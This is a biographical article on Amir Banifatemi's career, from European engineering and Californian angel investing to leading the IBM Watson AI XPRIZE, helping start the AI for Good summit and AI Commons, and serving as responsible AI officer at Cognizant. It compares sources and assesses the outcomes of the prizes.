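# Amir Banifatemi: a career from technology investing and XPRIZE to responsible AI at Cognizant

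## Who is Amir Banifatemi, and what did he do before XPRIZE?

Amir Banifatemi is an engineer, investor and organiser of technology competitions who works as Chief Responsible AI Officer at Cognizant, a large IT services company. Responsible AI means the policies, checks and roles an organisation uses to try to keep its AI systems safe, fair, accountable and lawful. According to Cognizant, he leads this work for its AI technologies and services. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, lists him on its page *Amir Banifatemi* as a member of two expert groups, one on the future of AI and one on trustworthy AI investment. Before Cognizant, he led the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million competition run by the US nonprofit XPRIZE, and helped start the UN's AI for Good Global Summit and the nonprofit AI Commons.

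Banifatemi had worked for more than fifteen years before he became a full-time investor. Almost everything public about that period comes from short biographies that he or his employers supplied, and these differ in places. Outside confirmation comes mostly from California sources and begins in 2011, with a local technology newsletter, a business weekly and an investor network's list of its officers. The longest account in his own words is an October 2017 interview about how and why he invested.

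### Education

Banifatemi studied in France. NFX's *Amir Banifatemi*, a profile on an investor network, lists a DEUG in sciences (a diploma for the first two years of university) from Paris-Sud and a master's in electrical and electronics engineering from the Université de Technologie de Compiègne. It also lists an MBA from HEC Paris and "Doctorate Studies" in systems design and cognitive sciences at Université René Descartes. Vator's *Amir Banifatemi*, a member profile on a startup site, dates the Compiègne degree to 1986 and the MBA to 1994.

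Sources disagree about whether Banifatemi has a doctorate. Cognizant says he holds one, in system design and cognitive sciences. So do two speaker biographies from his XPRIZE years, STATE Studio's *Amir Banifatemi* and CogX's *Amir Banifatemi*, which both name Paris Descartes as the university. The OECD page lists two master's degrees from Compiègne, in electrical engineering and biomedical sciences, and the MBA, but no doctorate. Vator doesn't list one either. Orange County Business Journal's *Amir Banifatemi* mentions "doctoral work", which, like the wording on NFX, could describe a finished or unfinished degree. None of these pages gives a thesis title, year or supervisor, so they don't settle whether he completed a doctorate.

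### From engineering to investing, 1986 to 2011

The NFX profile has the most complete dated list of his jobs:

| Years | Post | Organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986–87 | Design engineer | European Space Agency |
| 1987–88 | Research engineer | INSERM, France's national medical research institute |
| 1988–90 | Project director | Airbus |
| 1989–92 | National expert | European Commission |
| 1990–92 | Chief information officer | AP-HP, the public hospital system of Paris |
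| 1992–95 | Vice-president for medical innovations, investments and strategic planning | AP-HP |
| 1995–97 | General manager, Europe | Electromed International |
| 1997–99 | Founder and chief executive | A private company (no name given) |
| 1999–2002 | Co-founder and managing partner | The Business Model Institute |
| 2002–04 | Vice-president, marketing and business development | Critical Path |
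| 2004–05 | President | Agendize |
| 2004–11 | Managing partner | Bayspring Ventures |

The short biographies condense the first rows. Cognizant writes that he held "executive positions" at the European Space Agency, Airbus, AP-HP and the Commission, but the dated list has him starting at the space agency as a design engineer, in the year of his Compiègne degree. The OECD and STATE Studio biographies are closer to the list, saying that he began at the space agency and then held executive positions at the other three. "Executive" fits the hospital posts at least. "National expert" at the Commission sounds more like a specialist's role than a manager's, and it overlaps for two years with his job as chief information officer in Paris. The list doesn't show how he combined them.

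Banifatemi spent five years in two posts at AP-HP, his longest stay with any employer in Europe. The second post is the first on the list with "investments" in its title, and he did his MBA while he held it. He then moved towards selling and financing technology. Critical Path made messaging software for service providers, and Agendize makes tools that online merchants use to book appointments and take calls from their websites, according to Zonebourse's *Amir Banifatemi*, a profile on a financial data site.

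Zonebourse gives different dates for some of these jobs. It has him leaving Electromed in 1998, a year later than NFX does. The larger discrepancy is over Bayspring Ventures, where Zonebourse lists him as managing partner from 1998 and NFX from 2004, so he ran the firm for either thirteen years or seven. Merage Institute's *Amir Banifatemi*, written while he was president of an investor group in Orange County, mentions more than 14 years of advising startups. Counting back from 2012 or 2013 puts the start of that work in 1999 at the latest, but advising startups is not the same as managing a fund, so this doesn't settle when Bayspring began.

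### Tech Coast Angels and K5 Ventures

By then he was in southern California, where he invested in two ways. One was as an angel investor, someone who puts their own money into very young companies. In October 2017, Banifatemi described Tech Coast Angels, a network of angel investors, to the entrepreneur Sramana Mitra (2018) in *1Mby1M Virtual Accelerator Investor Forum*, a series of podcast interviews with investors. He said the network had about 340 members between Santa Barbara and San Diego, who each invested individually. Together, he said, they had invested close to $200 million, and other investors who joined their deals had added more than $2 billion.

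Mitra introduced Banifatemi as a former president of the network, and he said he had held the post until two years earlier, which would be about 2015. But TCA Venture Group's *TCA Orange County* lists him as president only of the Orange County chapter, where the network began in 1997, and only for 2012 and 2013, with a successor from 2014. Banifatemi was still on the board at the time of the interview.

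The newsletter socalTECH's *K5Launch Launches Venture Accelerator* (October 2011) reported that Banifatemi had also opened an accelerator in Irvine with three other angel investors, Ray Chan, David Cheng and Kai Tao. Accelerators give young companies some money and extensive coaching, help them build a first product and then present them to investors. This one focused on social and mobile technology startups. Chan said that it would "fill the void" left by angels and venture capitalists in the region, and he aimed to host, enable, connect or invest in 1,000 companies within five years.

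Whether they met that goal depends on which of those activities one counts. The Orange County Business Journal's undated entry on Banifatemi reports 1,200 companies "worked with, advised". Its entry on his co-founder, *Ray Chan*, reports a little over 100 investments and describes K5 as a former accelerator that had become an investor.

The investor was K5 Ventures, which Banifatemi and Chan ran together. Banifatemi told Mitra that the fund held about $12 million of its 12 partners' own money. First investments ranged from $10,000 for "a napkin idea" to $250,000. If a company made progress, K5 bought enough shares in each new round to keep its percentage steady, through the Series B, usually the second large round of venture capital. The most it had put into one company was about $1.5 million.

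These are small sums for a venture firm. If all of the more than 100 investments came out of the $12 million, the average company got less than $120,000, and the largest holding took up an eighth of the fund. NFX lists a higher range for his investments, $200,000 to $1.2 million, with a "sweet spot" of $600,000. The range is undated and may include follow-on money.

K5 made small investments, so it could do well from modest sales. It took stakes of 5 to 15 percent, according to the Business Journal's entry on Chan. Suppose it paid $250,000 for 10 percent of a company, and a larger firm then bought the company for $15 million. K5 would receive $1.5 million, six times its investment. That is a large gain for a $12 million fund but a negligible one for a $500 million fund, which needs a few companies that grow a hundred times larger. K5 would get this return only if the company sold before taking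 much venture capital, since each later round shrinks the share of any early investor who doesn't buy in again. Banifatemi made a similar point to Mitra, saying that once a company goes through one or two rounds with venture capitalists, early investors come under pressure and may never see the multiples they hoped for.

K5 gave its companies time as well as money. Banifatemi told Mitra that the partners worked with every company at least once a week on business development, patents and other matters, and that working so closely also helped them see who might one day buy it. With 12 partners and 100 companies, each partner would have had about eight companies, a heavy but possible load, and he said some of the companies had already failed. This hands-on approach also explains why K5 invested in China, Israel, India, Europe and Canada only because it had partners there. He saw little use in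 funding a company if nobody at the firm understood its surroundings.

### Starting from the problem

Banifatemi told Mitra that K5 began by looking for companies that used particular technologies, such as machine learning, data science and robotics. Working with founders convinced the partners that they should start from "real problems" and sort companies by domain: health, education, gender equality and the environment. A startup still had to be technically strong, but the technology was no longer the reason to invest. When he judged a company, he looked at the team, how well it had analysed its problem, whether the time was right, how much support the surroundings could give and how many people would benefit.

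In 2017, Banifatemi was seeing a lot of chatbots, customer-management software and blockchain projects, and a rush of initial coin offerings, in which a startup raises money by selling a new digital currency. He granted that all of these had merits, but he worried that he was hearing fewer and fewer ideas for "making humanity better and wealth distribution wider", at a time when almost anyone could get the tools to start a company.

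The other part was about money. Venture capitalists, as he described them, want a billion-dollar exit or returns of 10 to 30 times their investment, which most useful companies will never deliver. Mitra said there were about 70,000 seed investments against 1,200 Series A rounds, the first large round of venture capital, or fewer than two for every hundred seed investments. Banifatemi agreed that there was a crunch and thought that angels and small funds should step in, because they can back a company that looks small at the beginning. As an example of a problem worth solving, he described people he had seen in Tanzania building small drones, steered by ordinary telephones, to deliver blood. He expected that a buyer would acquire them for a modest sum or that subsidies would keep them going. He said investors should encourage more founders of that kind, and the founders shouldn't think about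 the exit, because money always comes to those who solve good problems.

That last claim is the weakest part of the argument. He had undercut it a few minutes earlier by saying that many companies that fix such specific problems are "either in despair" or end as acquihires, bought by a large corporation for their staff. He also gave no figure for K5's returns. The more modest claim, that a small fund can do well from companies too small to interest a large one, is easier to defend, and the arithmetic of a $15 million sale supports it.

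The companies he was proudest of don't quite fit the new rule either. Connectifier, from Orange County, built a search engine for recruiters. It used public information such as conference talks, publications and social media posts to score people on their skills, including people who weren't looking for a job. LinkedIn bought it after two and a half years, for much more than $15 million by his account. He said it answered a very specific question, how a recruiter finds the right person for a job, so in that sense it did start from a problem, though not one in health, education or the environment.

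Momentum Machines, in San Francisco, built a robot that makes hamburgers to order with no human involved. Banifatemi told Mitra that people objected that it would put workers out of a job. He mentioned the objection as a sign of the "buzz" around the company but didn't say whether he agreed with it. K5 had not worked much with Momentum Machines because the company soon left southern California.

He didn't name the teams whose work was closest to his list of domains. One team was working on sleep apnea and wanted to give health advice to anyone with some way of recording data, not only people who could afford a fitness tracker. Another was building a phone app to spot early signs of blindness without a visit to the doctor. He argued that such an app could be useful even if its accuracy were well short of perfect, because an early warning has value to someone who would otherwise get none. He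 did not discuss how a false alarm or a missed case might harm that person. The Business Journal also lists him as a co-founder of Bodymatter, which develops digital health tools.

The shift looks real but partial. Later in the same interview, he said K5 avoided medical devices because it was so focused on data science, robotics and AI, which means it chose investments by technology. K5 Ventures' *Supporting Founders with a vision for a better future*, a team page from 2020 or later, still describes the firm's investments as mostly in AI, automation and productivity.

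Banifatemi had joined XPRIZE in 2016 to lead its AI competition, and he was doing this alongside his work on the K5 fund when he spoke to Mitra. In a note for AI Commons' *Amir Banifatemi*, he later wrote that, after managing private and public technology funds, he now worked mostly on "market design and incentives" to let more people take part in innovation.

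## What did he do at XPRIZE?

At XPRIZE, Banifatemi first ran the $5 million IBM Watson AI XPRIZE competition and later held two senior posts in innovation and growth across the foundation. XPRIZE specialises in incentive prizes, which pay whoever reaches a stated goal first or best instead of funding chosen researchers in advance.

### How an incentive prize works

XPRIZE and a sponsor agree on a goal and a sum of money. According to Fortune (2018), the foundation's criteria require a prize to be "bold, audacious, and achievable" and to target a market failure, meaning something useful that businesses aren't supplying on their own. XPRIZE then publishes rules and appoints advisers, who choose the judges. Teams register, usually for a fee, and submit a plan. The judges eliminate teams in rounds, often with small milestone prizes along the way, and XPRIZE pays the main prizes after a final.

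The entrants pay for most of the work in between. Under the original rules for the AI prize, teams had to fund their own development but kept the intellectual property (XPRIZE, 2016).

As prize lead, Banifatemi organised the competition but didn't pick the winners. He told Eugene Demaitre, in an interview for *IBM Watson AI XPRIZE Names Top 2 Entries So Far* (2017), that XPRIZE doesn't judge teams and that its advisory board had spent a year choosing the judges. He spoke for the competition in the press and, with two colleagues, presented its first milestone award at a machine learning conference (Banifatemi, Khalaf and McGregor, *AI XPRIZE Milestone award*, 2017). He also told Demaitre that XPRIZE worked with governments, charities and technical bodies. The AI for Good summit in Geneva grew out of the same effort.

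### The IBM Watson AI XPRIZE

XPRIZE and IBM announced the competition in February 2016 at the TED conference in Vancouver. An early report, *IBM To Hold $5 Million Watson Artificial Intelligence Contest* (Vanian, 2016), described a contest to build something on Watson, IBM's AI platform, with $4.5 million for the winner. But by the June launch, XPRIZE had split that sum into $3 million, $1 million and $500,000 for the top three, and set aside another $500,000 for milestones and special accomplishments, according to *XPrize, IBM Watson Launch $5M Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Pennic, 2016). XPRIZE also told entrants, in answer to their questions, that they didn't have to use Watson and would get no advantage from doing so.

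Most XPRIZEs set one target for all teams, but this was the first "open" one, in which each team chose its own problem and had to show progress on it. The entries that XPRIZE (2017) described included a device that turns the buzzing of honeybees into advice on the health of the hive, a legal information service for victims of domestic violence, and a landfill that sorts its own recyclables. The format fitted the problem-first approach Banifatemi was taking at K5 Ventures.

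The competition was also meant to improve public opinion of AI. Peter Diamandis, XPRIZE's founder, said in the announcement that he was "sick and tired of the dystopian vision of artificial intelligence". XPRIZE told entrants that positive demonstrations would shift the public's view and speed up "adoption and acceptance". Banifatemi was milder, telling Demaitre that sensational accounts portrayed AI as bad for humanity and that the prize was meant to find uses where it could help. "There are multiple conversations about AI and risk; we're focusing on the positive aspects," he said, adding that "a larger conversation still has to happen."

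That is a reasonable aim for a prize, but a competition that collects good uses of AI can show only that they exist, not how common they are compared with harmful uses. It therefore couldn't settle the argument Diamandis was having.

The field shrank over four years:

| Date | Teams | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2017 | 147 | Entrants with accepted plans |
| December 2017 | 59 | Teams through the first round |
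| November 2018 | 30 | Teams chosen from a field of 62 |
| December 2019 | 10 | Semifinalists |
| February 2021 | 3 | Finalists |
| June 2021 | 1 | Grand prize winner |

Sources differ slightly on how many teams competed. The Orange County Business Journal reported 148 teams from 22 countries, while XPRIZE gave 147 at the time and "over 150" in its later history of the prize. Banifatemi told Demaitre that there were more than 10,000 applicants at first, so most never became competing teams. Kane, in *UC San Diego Researchers Selected for IBM Watson AI XPRIZE Competition*, counted only eight university-led teams among the 147.

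The number of teams grew from 59 to 62 during 2018, probably because of a "wild card" round. XPRIZE held two such rounds so that new teams could enter with advances that hadn't existed when the contest began. Banifatemi gave Demaitre the same reason, mentioning new knowledge, new data sets and faster chips.

The early rankings predicted the result poorly. XPRIZE (2017) published a top ten that December, and only five of those teams were still in the top ten a year later. Amiko AI, which makes tools for monitoring asthma patients' use of their medication, led the first ranking but missed the final three. Neither the eventual winner nor the third-placed team was in the first top ten. Banifatemi had warned that the judges were "taking a snapshot of where people are now".

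### How the judges compared unlike entries

Because projects as different as a malaria map and a maths tutor are hard to compare, judges in the early rounds measured each team partly against the standards in its own plan. This alone would reward teams for setting easy targets, so the 2016 rules also had them consider whether the problem was large, whether the approach was new and whether it would work outside the laboratory. The seven criteria included ethics, and the heaviest weight went to the potential for "exponential impact", roughly a benefit that becomes very large as the system spreads. According to Banifatemi, each team had three or four judges in the first round.

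McGregor (2022), in *Participation Interfaces for Human-Centered AI*, describes a later method that used a program called JointReview. He thanks Banifatemi, among other XPRIZE staff and consultants, for supporting its development. Reviewers ranked entries against each other, which avoids a common problem with marks, where one judge's seven can mean the same as another's nine. Software then looked for the overall order that conflicted least with these rankings. Finally, a small panel of judges could drag a team up or down the list and see how much each move conflicted with the rankings of the more than 30 reviewers.

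An invented example shows why the last step needed people. Suppose one judge ranks a malaria project above a tutoring project, a second ranks tutoring above beekeeping, and a third ranks beekeeping above malaria. No ranking can satisfy all three judges, and three different rankings each overrule only one. The software has no basis for choosing among those rankings, so people have to argue about which benefit matters more. In practice, the panel advanced most, but not all, of the teams the software had selected.

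The prize also had "Red Judges", who mentored teams and represented the interests of society during reviews. These duties are awkward to combine, since a mentor usually wants the team to get through. McGregor still thought well of the ethical checks. He argued in a later article that governments should push companies into the kind of self-examination the prize had required, according to a summary in the Digital Safety Research Institute's *A Scaled Multiyear Responsible AI Impact Assessment*.

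### The winners

XPRIZE had planned to end the competition on stage at TED in 2020, where the audience would help choose the winner. Banifatemi defended the idea to Demaitre: "The public can't evaluate technology, but it can voice its opinion on the impact." According to XPRIZE's *AI to solve global issues*, the ten semifinalists presented at TED's New York headquarters in February 2020, but the contest ended online in June 2021 because of COVID-19. An international jury picked the winner on four criteria: technical achievement, evidence of real-world impact, how far that impact could scale, and ethics and safety. The public voted only on a separate award for the most inspiring team.

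Zzapp Malaria, from Tel Aviv, won both the public vote and the $3 million grand prize. Its system predicts where and when weather will leave small pools of water, so that malaria campaigns can time their treatment of water to kill mosquito larvae. Aifred Health, from Montreal, took second place and $1 million for software that learns from the records of thousands of patients to help doctors choose a treatment for depression. Marinus Analytics, from Pittsburgh, came third and received $500,000. Its product, Traffic Jam, searches large amounts of data to help investigators find human traffickers and their victims. Fierce Healthcare reported the same winners and prize amounts for second and third place.

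Teams earned no points for using Watson, but all three finalists had ties to IBM by the end. Real News Magazine's *Grand Prize winner announced in $5m IBM Watson AI XPRIZE Competition* (2021), a copy of the official announcement, reports that Zzapp and Marinus used IBM software and that IBM was providing Aifred with millions of patient records. Sponsors often help finalists, and these ties don't show that the jury favoured IBM's customers. Still, IBM got good advertising from a contest that was formally neutral about its products.

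### From prize lead to Chief Innovation and Growth Officer

Banifatemi was no longer running the AI prize day to day when it ended. RTInsights' *IBM Watson AI XPRIZE Enters Final Stage of Competition* (2020) names Devin Krotman as the prize's director in January 2020. XPRIZE still called Banifatemi its prize lead in December 2017, but a 2018 speaker page from Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economics conference, lists him as Group Lead for New Frontier Technologies. XPRIZE (2018) called him General Manager for Innovation and Growth by 30 November 2018, and XPRIZE (2020) called him Chief Innovation and Growth Officer on 17 November 2020. He may have started each job somewhat before these dates.

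As general manager, he also worked on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a $10 million contest to build robots through which a person can see, touch and move around in a distant place. The 2019 Future Grind podcast *XPRIZE and Collaborative Innovation with Amir Banifatemi* describes him as "directly involved", and another podcast, Going Deep with Aaron, calls him an executive adviser to both the AI and Avatar prizes. *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (Behnke, Adams and Locke, 2023) reports that 99 teams registered, 17 reached the final in November 2022, and NimbRo, from the University of Bonn, won.

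XPRIZE also ran a multimillion-dollar competition for rapid COVID tests while he was a senior officer there. His role in it, if any, is unclear.

Banifatemi's link to the $500,000 Pandemic Response Challenge is much firmer. XPRIZE ran the contest with Cognizant, his later employer, from November 2020 to March 2021, and he spoke for XPRIZE at both the launch and the announcement of the winners. Cognizant sponsored the contest and helped shape its content. Cognizant's *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge* explains that the company's AI researchers had written the paper behind the contest. They also supplied example models for teams to improve on.

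Unlike in the AI prize, every team in this competition had the same task. In the first phase, teams built a model to predict daily COVID-19 cases in each region. XPRIZE's *Challenge Guidelines* (2020) set out the scoring. Teams had to submit their models by 22 December, and the organisers then tested them against new case numbers for three weeks, so nobody could fit a model to the answers. A Cognizant tool called the "Robo Judge" ranked the models by their error per 100,000 people, and human judges also considered qualities such as originality. In the second phase, teams built models that recommended policies such as closing schools or restricting travel. A good model had to keep both infections and the burden of the restrictions low, which is a trade-off because the strictest plan usually gives the fewest cases.

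More than 100 teams entered and 48 reached the second phase. Cognizant (2021) announced that VALENCIA IA4COVID19, from Spain, had won first place and JSI vs COVID, from Slovenia, second place, though they split the prize money equally. The Spanish team had been working since March 2020 with its regional government, which was already using its forecasts. Banifatemi said he hoped local governments worldwide would build the winning methods into their emergency plans.

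### What the prizes achieved

Zzapp is the best argument for the AI prize. On its current page about the competition, XPRIZE reports that Zzapp has worked in seven countries, protected more than a million people, and been twice as cost-effective as handing out bed nets in towns and cities. XPRIZE cites no study for these figures, and the same page wrongly lists NimbRo, which won the Avatar prize, as the winner of the AI prize. The claims may well be right, but they need a better source. XPRIZE makes no comparable claim there about Aifred or Marinus. Marinus dates from 2014, two years before the competition began, so it did not come about because of the prize.

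Critics of incentive prizes object that they move the risk from the sponsor to the entrants. XPRIZE's own estimate is that teams in the AI prize worked more than 7 million hours for a $5 million purse, or about 70 cents an hour at most. For the Pandemic Response Challenge, it counts more than 1.99 million hours, which comes to 25 cents an hour. XPRIZE presents such totals as a sign of success, which they are for a sponsor, but they include months of unpaid work by teams that left in the first round. Many entrants were companies that would have been building their product anyway, so the burden on them was lighter, but the prize also caused less of the work than the totals suggest.

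*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists twelve XPRIZEs that had ended, of which nine paid out, one made a partial award and two, for cheap genome sequencing and a Moon landing, made none. The AI prize was bound to have a winner because its judges compared teams with each other, but this also makes the result harder to interpret. The jury judged Zzapp the best of the available entries, whereas a team that lands on the Moon has met a definite goal.

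A second objection, which could be made against the Avatar contest, is that prizes reward a good demonstration more than lasting use. Behnke and his co-authors think the contest significantly advanced the field, but they write that teams hoping to sell their robots still had to identify "viable use cases", and that everyday use would require simpler and cheaper machines. The AI prize did better, at least in its judging criteria. Its early rounds gave most weight to potential, but the final jury asked for evidence of impact that had already happened.

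Defenders reply that the purse is only part of what entrants get. Banifatemi told Demaitre that teams needed experts, data and funding, and that publicity could help them find all three. XPRIZE reports that funding for competitors in the AI prize rose by 470 percent while it ran. BriefGlance's *Beyond the Finish Line* (2026) cites XPRIZE's figures for all its past entrants, which credit them with generating $31 billion in social and economic value and raising $2.6 billion in 2025 alone. These sums are far bigger than any purse, but they include whatever the teams would have raised without XPRIZE. Investment in AI companies in general grew greatly over those years, and judges pick teams that already look promising. A fairer test would compare teams that narrowly made a round with teams that narrowly missed it. The AI prize would have suited this test because it ranked teams and cut them repeatedly.

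## What was his part in AI for Good, AI Commons and international AI policy?

Banifatemi chaired the programme committee of the first AI for Good Global Summit, a conference on using AI for social and development goals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, hosted it in Geneva on 7–9 June 2017. He also co-founded AI Commons, a nonprofit that aims to make AI knowledge, data and tools a shared resource, and has served on expert groups at two intergovernmental bodies. The summit is now a large annual event. AI Commons is much smaller, and its output so far is mostly meetings, papers and drafts.

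### How the summit began

The summit followed a narrower agreement about the AI prize. XPRIZE wrote in 2016 that it had signed a partnership with the ITU, which would propose judges, help find data sets and test environments for the teams, and offer them mentors. That October, the ITU held a panel on AI at an assembly in Hammamet, Tunisia. It ended with the announcement of a two-day event with the AI XPRIZE, planned for the following summer, according to XPRIZE's *A.I. Standards* (2016).

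By June the event had grown to three days, with XPRIZE as co-organiser and 20 UN agencies as partners. In ITU's *Closing Session* (2017), a transcript of the final meeting, secretary-general Houlin Zhao counted more than 470 speakers and participants and close to 5,000 people watching online. Claims about the wider audience are much less precise. Zhao believed that more than 100 million people had seen, heard or read about the event. Dave O'Leary, in IT World Canada's *The summit of AI for social good*, credited it with "meaningfully impacting" 7.2 billion people, nearly the entire world population.

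ITU's official programme, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), shows that the days began with talks to everyone. Participants then split into "breakthrough groups", 16 in all, and a rapporteur from each group took its proposals back to the full meeting the same day. UN agencies led many of the groups on problems they already dealt with: the World Food Programme on hunger, the World Health Organization on health and UNICEF on disaster relief. Banifatemi had also come to favour considering the problem before the technology while at K5 Ventures.

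### Who founded it

Banifatemi's biographies differ on how large a part he played in starting AI for Good. Cognizant's says he "initiated the AI for Good movement", and Leonardo/ISAST, an arts and science organisation, uses the same words. The biography on ITU's *About us* page calls him a co-founder of the movement who "helped establish" the summit. His World Economic Forum biography says only that he contributed to establishing it.

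The ITU credits institutions, writing on the same page that the "spark" came from its collaboration with the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE. In an article for the ITU in about 2019, XPRIZE likewise wrote that the two organisations had come together to "co-create and launch" the summit.

Other people have also been credited with founding the summit. O'Leary calls Stephen Ibaraki, an investor and technology writer, its founder. According to O'Leary, Ibaraki arranged a briefing on AI for the technology heads of UN agencies in October 2015, met the ITU in May 2016 and later introduced XPRIZE to it. O'Leary and Ibaraki were partners in the same investment firm, so this account is hardly independent, but Ibaraki did moderate both the panel in Tunisia and the opening session in Geneva. The ITU calls Frederic Werner, who runs strategy and operations for AI for Good, a "co-creator" of the summit, and GZERO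 Media calls him a co-founder in *How AI for Good is tackling the digital divide* (2025).

The dates don't quite match either. AI Commons' *AI For Good Global Summit 2017* includes an unsigned first-person note, apparently by Banifatemi, since the writer is proud to have chaired the summit's "design and programming". He traces the summit to an early 2016 meeting between the leaders of XPRIZE and the ITU. If that is right, the two organisations were already talking before Ibaraki introduced them. Perhaps the leaders met first and Ibaraki's introduction then led to an agreement. The public announcements came later in 2016, which fits either version.

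The best evidence of Banifatemi's role comes from the event itself. On the last afternoon, XPRIZE's chief executive, Marcus Shingles, thanked three people by name: Reinhard Scholl of the ITU, Ibaraki, and Banifatemi, whom he called "critical in pulling this together". ITU's list of speakers has the AI XPRIZE's prize lead, which was Banifatemi's job, as programme committee chair. A year later, ITU's *AI For Good Global Summit* described Ibaraki as a member of the committee. So "co-founder" is fair for Banifatemi, but "initiated the movement" is too strong, because two organisations and at least four people helped to set it up.

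He kept a role in the summit after 2017, though XPRIZE's role became smaller. The ITU organised the second summit, in May 2018, and XPRIZE was one of several partners, according to XPRIZE's *News + Content Team Portal*. Biographies from that period call him the summit's curator, and the ITU still lists him among its "programme curators". Most of the others on that list are scientists who apply machine learning to the climate and the Earth, so a curator probably looks after one strand of the programme, not the whole summit.

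### What he wanted from it

Banifatemi was optimistic about work in an article for *AI for social good* (2017), an issue of ITU News magazine published before the summit. He expected AI to take over complex tasks and let people move to "more creative and innovative responsibilities". But he also wrote of growing concern that reasoning and decisions might soon pass from people to machines.

He proposed a code of ethics, with practical standards for building and using AI, to reinforce the role of humans. He also wanted "smart regulations and oversight", and thought regulation should keep pace with the technology. He wanted tools, data and technology to be available to everyone "in a democratic way", and the public to join a debate that specialists had dominated.

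Banifatemi was more cautious in this article than when he told Demaitre that the prize was focusing on the positive aspects of AI. The magazine filed it under "Challenges and Risks". But his proposals were general, and he didn't say which uses of AI needed rules or who should write them. Regulation that keeps pace with AI is also very hard to deliver. Equal access raises the more practical question of who would pay for the data and computers, which he tried to answer with AI Commons.

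### Criticism of the summit

Two speakers at the closing session warned the AI community about its own enthusiasm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told researchers to listen to people working on the ground and to learn humility from medicine, where the patient comes before the treatment. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, described an eye-care project in Africa. Some villagers had to walk three to five days to reach the hospital and didn't believe that anyone would operate on them when they arrived. The project gave them certificates promising an operation, which built trust even though the hospital would have treated them without one. Norvig concluded that the technical work is often a small part of such a project.

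The digital anthropologist Payal Arora has made a harsher version of this complaint, criticising AI for Good as paternalistic towards the Global South. A summit in Geneva is open to that charge because experts and agencies meet in a rich country to decide what poorer countries need. The 2017 format partly addressed this by giving the lead to organisations that knew the problems, but a UN agency that works on hunger still lacks the first-hand experience of a farmer who is short of food.

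The 2025 summit caused a dispute about the influence of companies and governments. Shortly before the keynote by Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies the harms of AI, the organisers asked her to change mentions of Israel, Palestine and genocide, and negative comments about technology companies. She later released the original version. She also pointed out that 45 percent of main-stage speakers came from industry and less than 10 percent from academia and civil society combined.

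The first summit, whose programme committee Banifatemi chaired, had a different mix of speakers. The 2017 programme lists 32 keynote and plenary speakers, not counting welcome messages, panels and group reports. About nine worked for companies and about twelve for universities or research institutes. Birhane may have classified people differently, and several of the 2017 speakers had ties to both business and research, but the gap is too wide for these factors to explain all of it.

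Russell's remarks in 2017 are a decent argument for inviting companies. He noted that the Red Cross uses the delivery firm DHL for much of its logistics, and that researchers would be presumptuous to think they could do it better. The more serious complaint is that a speaker was asked to soften her criticism of companies, which this argument doesn't justify. Nothing in the public record connects Banifatemi with that request.

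### AI Commons and the idea of a commons

Speakers at the 2017 summit also discussed who should own AI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, proposed a public laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. He thought that without one, a few corporations would probably end up owning most of the technology. Russell agreed that major advances should stay in the public domain but doubted that a new institution with a very large staff was the way to keep them there.

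AI Commons took a looser approach, trying to connect and share what people already had. AI Commons' *Events* dates its start to 2016, when it was "not an organization but a conversation" about whether AI would increase inequality or become shared infrastructure. By mid-2018, Les Rencontres Économiques was introducing Banifatemi as a co-founder of the "AI Commons Initiative". The formal announcement came at the Geneva summit in May 2019. An early description on P2P Foundation's *AI Commons* gives its aim as a "knowledge hub" that anyone could use and that would also inform policy and investment.

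Its first concrete proposal was a Data Commons to support work on the UN's development goals. XPRIZE and Ocean Protocol, a project for sharing and trading data, led the proposal at the May 2018 summit, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, contributed the framework. The reasoning is that a charity or a small health ministry may understand its problem well but lack the data to train a model, while another organisation has suitable data and no reason to publish it. Using a data set doesn't wear it out, so letting a second organisation use it costs almost nothing.

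If the ministry receives free satellite images and wants to predict where malaria will spread, it still needs records of past cases, a suitable algorithm, computers to train the model and someone who knows how to do it. In February 2019, AI Commons gave a presentation in Dubai called "From Data Commons to AI Commons", which widened the idea of a data commons to include algorithms, computing power and talent.

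This made the idea more useful but much harder to carry out. Anyone can copy data and code almost for free, but a computer or an engineer can do only so much work at a time. A commons that includes computers and engineers needs someone to pay for them and someone to decide whose project goes first. But sharing only data and code could make ownership more concentrated, because big companies already have the computers and staff to make the most of what is shared.

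Banifatemi returned to the subject in a 2021 Springer book chapter, "Democratizing AI for Humanity: A Common Goal". AI Commons lists his co-authors as Nicolas Miailhe, founder of the think tank The Future Society; the AI researcher R. Buse Çetin; and Konstantinos Karachalios, who had led the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE. The title repeats the claim in his 2017 article that wide access to AI is a common goal, and the choice of co-authors suggests he saw standards and governance as part of the work.

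### The restart since 2025

In April 2025, AI Commons changed its view of the problem and began describing AI as an ecosystem without a "coordination layer". It now argued that the pieces of a commons existed but didn't work together. A two-day meeting that December launched "AI Commons 2.0". The participants included the Wikimedia Foundation, the open-model group EleutherAI, Creative Commons, which writes standard copyright licences, and Common Crawl, which maintains a free archive of web pages. Each already ran part of a commons. After a day with funders in March 2026, AI Commons reached a similar conclusion about money, that coordination was lacking rather than capital.

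That is plausible for data and licences, where shared formats could save everybody time, but less convincing for computing power, which is scarce because it is expensive.

The group has also moved from access towards rights. Its manifesto of March 2026, which AI Commons quotes on its home page, argues that AI came from all of us, so people are "not outsiders asking for access" but its source. On this view, creators have a right to know how developers used their work. The two aims conflict because a commons grows when material flows freely, and a right to refuse or set conditions slows that flow. A good licence could ease the conflict, though not remove it, by making permission quick to give and machine-readable.

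### What AI Commons has built

AI Commons' closest thing to a product is its work on licences. In 2018 and 2019 it worked on a licence that used smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, to record who had contributed to an AI system and what they had consented to. Its successor, the "AI Model and Data Permission Layer" (AMPL), is meant to make permission to train on someone's work explicit and portable. According to AI Commons' *Initiatives*, AMPL was still in development in 2026. A licence works only if developers respect it, so its value will depend on courts and governments as well as on its design.

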